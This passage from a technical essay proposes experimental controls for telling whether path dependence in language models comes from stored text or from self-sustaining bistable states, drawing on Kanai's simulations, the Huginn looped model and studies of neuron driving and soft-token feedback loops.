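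Kanai chose a bistable system for this example, so the simulation shows that a workspace can have hysteresis, but not that it is likely to. The simulation is most useful for its vertical axis, which measures how far the workspace passes information on. Ignition has to be widespread, so this measure is more relevant than the activity of a few units. An experimenter who sweeps Huginn's input could likewise record how strongly one token's state affects the others.

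In another of Kanai's simulations, a route through the workspace was almost closed to very small disturbances but opened for larger ones, and it was most effective at an input size of about 1.05. The Jacobian's eigenvalues at a resting state describe only very small disturbances, so they would not reveal such a route, but testing with pulses of several sizes would.

### Path dependence through written text

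The experiments on sycophancy showed that stored text can make a model's answers depend on its history, so this kind of path dependence is easy to produce and proves little. An ordinary transformer without random choices or outside interference can recompute from the text alone everything it carries forward, so two runs with identical text continue identically, whatever happened before.

*Leverage Is Not Reach* (2026) shows that persistence can be a misleading sign of bistability. Driving a single neuron changed the language in which a model wrote, and the model continued in the new language in 83% to 100% of cases after the drive stopped. When undriven models were given an opening in the new language, they continued in it for 11 of 12 prompts, compared with none of the 12 with a normal opening. The text alone was enough to maintain the change, so the study attributes the persistence to context,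 "not bistability".

Similarly, *Old Habits Die Hard* reports that earlier turns in a conversation stop having an influence when the conversation is inconsistent. This is consistent with the model continuing whatever pattern it finds in the text, although a new topic might also switch off a self-sustaining state.

Several controls can separate stored text from a state that sustains itself:

- **Copy the text without the state.** Give the text from one run to a fresh copy of the model and recompute all its stored vectors. If the behaviour continues, the text is sufficient. Recomputing matters after an intervention such as driving a neuron, because the old vectors still contain its effects.
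- **Copy the state without the text.** Put the state from run A into run B, which has a different text, and keep looping. If the response soon matches that of an undisturbed run B, the carried-over state is not sustaining itself.
- **Keep the text constant.** Compare the two histories only at a point where the visible text is identical, and let the model loop without writing more.

In Huginn, an experimenter could combine these controls by carrying the state from one token to the next, as Geiping and colleagues did. The experimenter could then vary the text and the carried state independently. If the response still depends on the carried state after hundreds of loops on the same text, the case for bistability is strong.

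Ordinary language models need a different loop. *Chaos and bifurcations in continuous language-model feedback* (2026) feeds a model a fixed prompt followed by a "soft token", a blend of tokens that the model produced in the previous step. Only the soft token carries anything forward, since there is no growing text for the model to reread. The model also doesn't choose words at random, so random choice can't create clusters.

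The study also adds a vector of adjustable strength to the residual stream, usually no more than 12% of the stream's average size, and traces how the loop's long-run behaviour changes. It finds both bifurcations and chaos. In a chaotic loop, the state never settles and tiny differences keep growing, so two runs with different starts can differ at every later step even if the loop doesn't have two stable states. Where the loop settles, an experimenter could raise and then lower the vector's strength, once with the soft token carried over between steps and once with it reset to the same value at every step. If the results for rising and falling strength differed only when the token was carried over, and still differed when the strength was changed more slowly, the loop itself would have hysteresis.
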